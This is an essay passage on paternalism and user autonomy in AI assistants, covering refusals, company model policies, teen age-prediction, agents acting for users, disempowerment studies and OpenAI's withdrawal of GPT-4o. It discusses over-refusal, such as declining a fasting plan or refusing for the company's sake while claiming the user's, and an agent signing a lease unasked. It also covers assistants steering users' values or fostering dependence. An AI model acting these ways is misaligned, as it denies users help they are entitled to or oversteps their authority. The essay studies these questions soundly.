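Leon, who is 45, asks an AI assistant for a plan for a ten-day fast, and it refuses. He can still fast, just as Owen can still bet somewhere else when one website turns him away, so a refusal normally leaves the decision to the user. It can still be paternalistic on Quong's definition if the company withheld the plan because it doubted that people like Leon could judge the risk. The refusal may also fail to protect Leon, because he may fast anyway with worse information.

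Refusals harm users more as people come to rely on a few AI assistants for most of their questions. If every assistant refuses the same requests, refusing begins to have much the same effect as removing the option, so the companies' rules on what to refuse matter.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's published rules for how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect user freedom and behave safely. The *Model Spec* (2025), in its 27 October version, sets out three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. Because these goals can conflict, the models should follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank developers' instructions, which in turn outrank users' instructions. Within those limits, OpenAI aims to give users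 as much autonomy as is safe and feasible.

Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to them, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

The two documents would probably lead to similar answers about Leon's fast, but they differ in structure. Anthropic treats danger to the user alone as a special case in which his decision should usually prevail. OpenAI's second goal mentions harm to users together with harm to others, while Mill kept the two apart. Neither company accepts Feinberg's personal sovereignty, under which nobody may weigh Leon's decision against his health. They don't have to, because declining to write Leon a diet plan doesn't force him to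 eat.

OpenAI's third goal shows that some refusals protect only the company. An assistant might refuse to help Leon because a newspaper could print the conversation if he collapsed. A company may protect itself, but it should not tell him it is refusing for his sake.

Refusals that protect other people are easier to defend than refusals that protect users from themselves. If a man asks how to read his ex-girlfriend's messages without her knowing, refusing takes away nothing he was entitled to, because who reads her messages is her decision. Requests that could come from very different people are harder. A nurse, a novelist and someone planning suicide might all ask what dose of a common medicine is lethal. Anthropic's constitution suggests thinking about everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would be the best policy for all of them.

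That reasoning makes a refusal less insulting to the nurse, because nobody has judged her in particular. But the refusal still isn't protection of others in Mill's sense, because the rule burdens the nurse to protect some other users from themselves. Gerald Dworkin called this *impure* paternalism. For the suicidal user, the rule may be only soft paternalism, since a crisis can make a choice less than voluntary. The assistant could first ask why the user wants to know and say where to get help, which might save the suicidal user and would delay the nurse by a minute.

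A company can also override a user's choice without refusing anything. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a conversation when it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. This interferes more directly than an open refusal, because the company had offered users a choice of model and then overrode it in the conversations where some of them cared about it most. If the company had good evidence that the other model was safer for people in distress, it could have told users when the switch happened and let adults who were not in distress switch back.

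### Users who are, or seem to be, under eighteen

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least eighteen, while OpenAI admits teenagers under different rules from adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged thirteen to seventeen. Its commitments include putting teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and treating them neither as small children nor as adults. The models are to take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual role-play, dangerous activities, drugs and disordered eating.

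Children's autonomy is still developing, so protecting teenagers from some of their own choices needs less justification than protecting Leon from his. But Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that people who aren't yet fully able to govern their own lives have a right to take part in doing so. If a sixteen-year-old asks how to tell her parents she wants to leave school, that right counts against simply referring her to an adult. An assistant can help her work out what she wants to say and still encourage her to talk to a teacher. Excluding her altogether would be simpler and would remove the danger, but she would also lose that help.

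To apply different rules to minors, the company must also know who is a minor. By January 2026, OpenAI was using software in most of its markets to predict which users were under eighteen. When it announced this, OpenAI (2026) also said it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for adults, on the principle of "treating adults like adults". When the prediction is uncertain, the company applies the teenage rules, which an adult can have lifted by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

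Most adults would probably accept this if it protected children, just as they show identification to buy alcohol. But an adult whose interests or way of writing resemble a teenager's has to prove his age when his neighbour doesn't, which Walker thought could be demeaning. That adult may also not want to send a company his photograph to ask about contraception. Even an accurately applied age limit doesn't show whether a particular seventeen-year-old understands the risk she is asking about.

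### What an agent does in someone's name

A ranking changes what Hana knows about, and a refusal changes what help Leon gets. An *agent*, software that carries out tasks for its user, can change what that user owes other people. Omar tells an agent to find him a flat for under £1,200 a month and deal with the landlord. It finds one for £1,150 and accepts a two-year lease. If that lease binds Omar, the agent has used one of his normative powers, in Westlund's sense, to make a commitment he never considered.

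When Omar told the agent to "deal with the landlord", he left some decisions to it, such as which day to write. But where he will live for two years is a decision of practical importance, and his instruction doesn't show that he had made it. A human assistant would have rung him first. An agent should also check with its user before it makes a promise, spends a large sum, or does anything else hard to undo. It need not ask about every email, and if it did, the user would soon stop reading the requests.

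The landlord also has a claim, because he thinks he has reached an agreement with Omar. It would be unfair if Omar could keep the agent's good bargains and disown its bad ones. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar attempt by Air Canada to avoid responsibility for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. Someone who uses software to speak for him should normally be responsible for what it says, which gives Omar another reason to want control over the agent.

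Some messages matter because of who composed them. Scanlon wanted to choose his wife's present himself, and a widow may want her husband's oldest friend to write his own letter of condolence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found conversations in which users had an assistant write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, across fifty to a hundred or more exchanges. The assistant also gave instructions, such as to wait three or four hours before replying. The users seemed to send these messages with little or no change.

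Such a user may not have lost a decision, since he asked for the words and chose to send them. The woman who receives his messages may have lost more. She is making an important decision, whether to go on seeing him, and part of her evidence about what he is like comes from software. Even if he has told her nothing false about himself, he has let her mistake the wit and patience in those messages for his own.

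### Users who want the machine to decide

The messages came from a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sharma and colleagues call someone *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One model screened out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe.

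Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant's replies could badly distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day for a service with a hundred million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

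More than 95 percent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but this is a fairly loose measure of agreement on a four-point scale, since it counts "mild" as agreeing with both "none" and "moderate".

Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 percent of conversations that a user had actually done something out of line with his values. Some users had sent a message the assistant drafted and immediately regretted it, and "it wasn't me" was a typical complaint. The researchers regard the figure as a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to the chat. But regret is an uncertain sign, since many people instantly regret messages they wrote themselves, and someone who has stopped consulting her own values may regret nothing.

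In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours that they think support human agency. They used one language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and another to mark the answers. In the messages for "Defer Important Decisions", the user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for not deciding herself, such as stress. The assistant scores well if it hands the decision back to her.

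The average score on these tests was 39.2 percent. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. The typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

They also depend on a debatable view of what respect requires. If a friend asks which of two jobs to take, "only you can decide that" may be true, but it isn't much help, and it may be no more respectful than "I'd take the one in Leeds, because you hated commuting." Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for such decisions after one brief exchange. This is sensible, because the assistant has read only two paragraphs about the user's life. But that reason to doubt the advice would weaken if the assistant knew the user better,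 and it doesn't show that users lose any authority over the decision by asking.

In another of the six behaviours, "Avoid Value Manipulation", the imaginary user cares a great deal about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to choose between that and a conventional benefit such as money. The assistant loses points for steering her towards the money. Anthropic's models scored worst on this behaviour, with 25.1 percent, although they were the best at handing decisions back. An assistant could leave every decision to its user and still keep nudging her towards values that aren't hers. In Enoch's terms, this might gradually alienate her from her own life even though she remained sovereign.

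People also disagree about these matters. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, their agreement with one another was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The marking model agreed more with their average judgment, at 0.58. Its marks are therefore a decent summary of what people think, but they can't be used to establish whether people are right.

Users who willingly hand over decisions can exercise their autonomy, lose it, or do both. Laitinen and Sahlgren include consenting to guidance from others among the things a person can do autonomously, but they also cite Kant's view that someone who blindly obeys an authority no longer governs himself. A man who lets an assistant plan his meals for a month, for example, makes one decision himself and leaves ninety to the assistant. If he cares about eating well and not about menus, this seems a perfectly good use of his authority,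 like hiring an accountant.

Oshana would object if the assistant gained power over the direction of his whole life, even if he had happily agreed to it. Decisions about meals don't raise that worry. But Sharma and colleagues also describe users who consulted Claude before virtually every action, asked it whether to shower or eat first, and said they could not make a decision. Sharma and colleagues are right that deference isn't a problem in itself, since adults sometimes choose to submit to someone else's authority. The trouble is that these users no longer seem able to go back to deciding for themselves. In Mackenzie's terms, they lack self-trust, though many of them may have lacked it before they started using Claude.

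Anthropic's constitution proposes judging a user's reliance on AI by whether the user would endorse it on reflection, a test that resembles Dworkin's theory of autonomy. Someone who wants working code may be glad not to learn programming, but someone who wants to become a programmer would not be. The test works well for code, but less well for a person who already reflects by asking the assistant what to think. It would help to also ask whether she could stop relying on the assistant tomorrow, and whether she would notice if its advice became bad.

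Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which gives companies a reason not to examine these interactions closely. If a company trains its models on such ratings, the models may learn to encourage people to hand over more and more decisions. The researchers also found that these interactions became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They don't know why, and the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

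### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Sometimes a company withdraws the AI model itself. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users without warning. Thousands protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the decision on 29 January.

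In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest over GPT-4o's removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user mourned a companion called Rui, who she believed could not exist on another model. Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

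Lai also checked whether people who complained about losing a choice were more likely to claim that OpenAI had violated their rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9 percent of the others. It appeared in 51.6 percent of posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private grief into a collective protest, but the numbers show only that people who write about being forced also tend to write about rights. The 1,482 posts also came from just 381 accounts.

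Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. About 40 percent of the posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to OpenAI's changes. Of these, 37 percent appealed to trust and a continuing relationship, 31 percent to the model's way of responding, 29 percent to users' rights, and 28 percent to the lack of an equivalent alternative. (A post could give two reasons.) The posts came from people who joined a campaign, so they don't show how most users felt.

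According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), research on attachment supports interpreting the campaign as grief over a replaced model rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That may be right about many of the posts, but people who are grieving can still have a valid claim. A tenant may weep over losing her home and also be right that her landlord owed her two months' notice. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user describes crying all morning, then immediately asks to be allowed to choose the earlier model again.

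In one sense, OpenAI restricted these people's choices by removing an option they had been using, and for some of them that option mattered a great deal to how their lives went. But a restriction wrongs someone only if it interferes with a decision she had the authority to make, and no user had the authority to decide that OpenAI should keep running a particular model. Running a model takes computers and staff, which the company may use for something else, just as a surgeon may retire or a baker may stop making a loaf that one customer loves.

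Users also didn't lose GPT-4o completely. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the retired models would remain available through the company's API, which lets developers connect the models to their own software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to build their own versions of it. For someone who can't program, this is a much poorer option than opening an app. Wu adds that the API's latest fixed copy dated from November 2024, so it wasn't quite the version people had been talking to.

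One protester compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes a child's plate away and claims to know what she wants. The comparison would fit if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to cure people of their attachment to it. In January 2026, OpenAI instead said that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, and reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. (That figure presumably counts the many free users who could no longer choose it.) But OpenAI had earlier presented GPT-5's lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement on GPT-4o, so its motive may have been partly paternalistic. If so, the protesters could fairly object to the paternalism without having a right to the model.

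The strongest complaint from GPT-4o's users is about how OpenAI treated people who had come to rely on the model. OpenAI had made it the default, given it a warm manner, and charged many people to use it. Schulz's nursing-home residents declined after their visits stopped, which suggests that ending something like companionship may hurt people. A user could reasonably reject an arrangement that let OpenAI remove the model overnight, when it could easily have given her a few months' notice and a way to save her conversations. By that standard, the removal in August 2025 was clearly wrong. The two weeks' notice in 2026 was better, but still short for someone whose business or daily routine depended on the model.

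OpenAI also said that the protesters' feedback had shaped its replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. These settings gave users real control, and may have been enough for some of them. But on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after withdrawing GPT-4o, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT as well.
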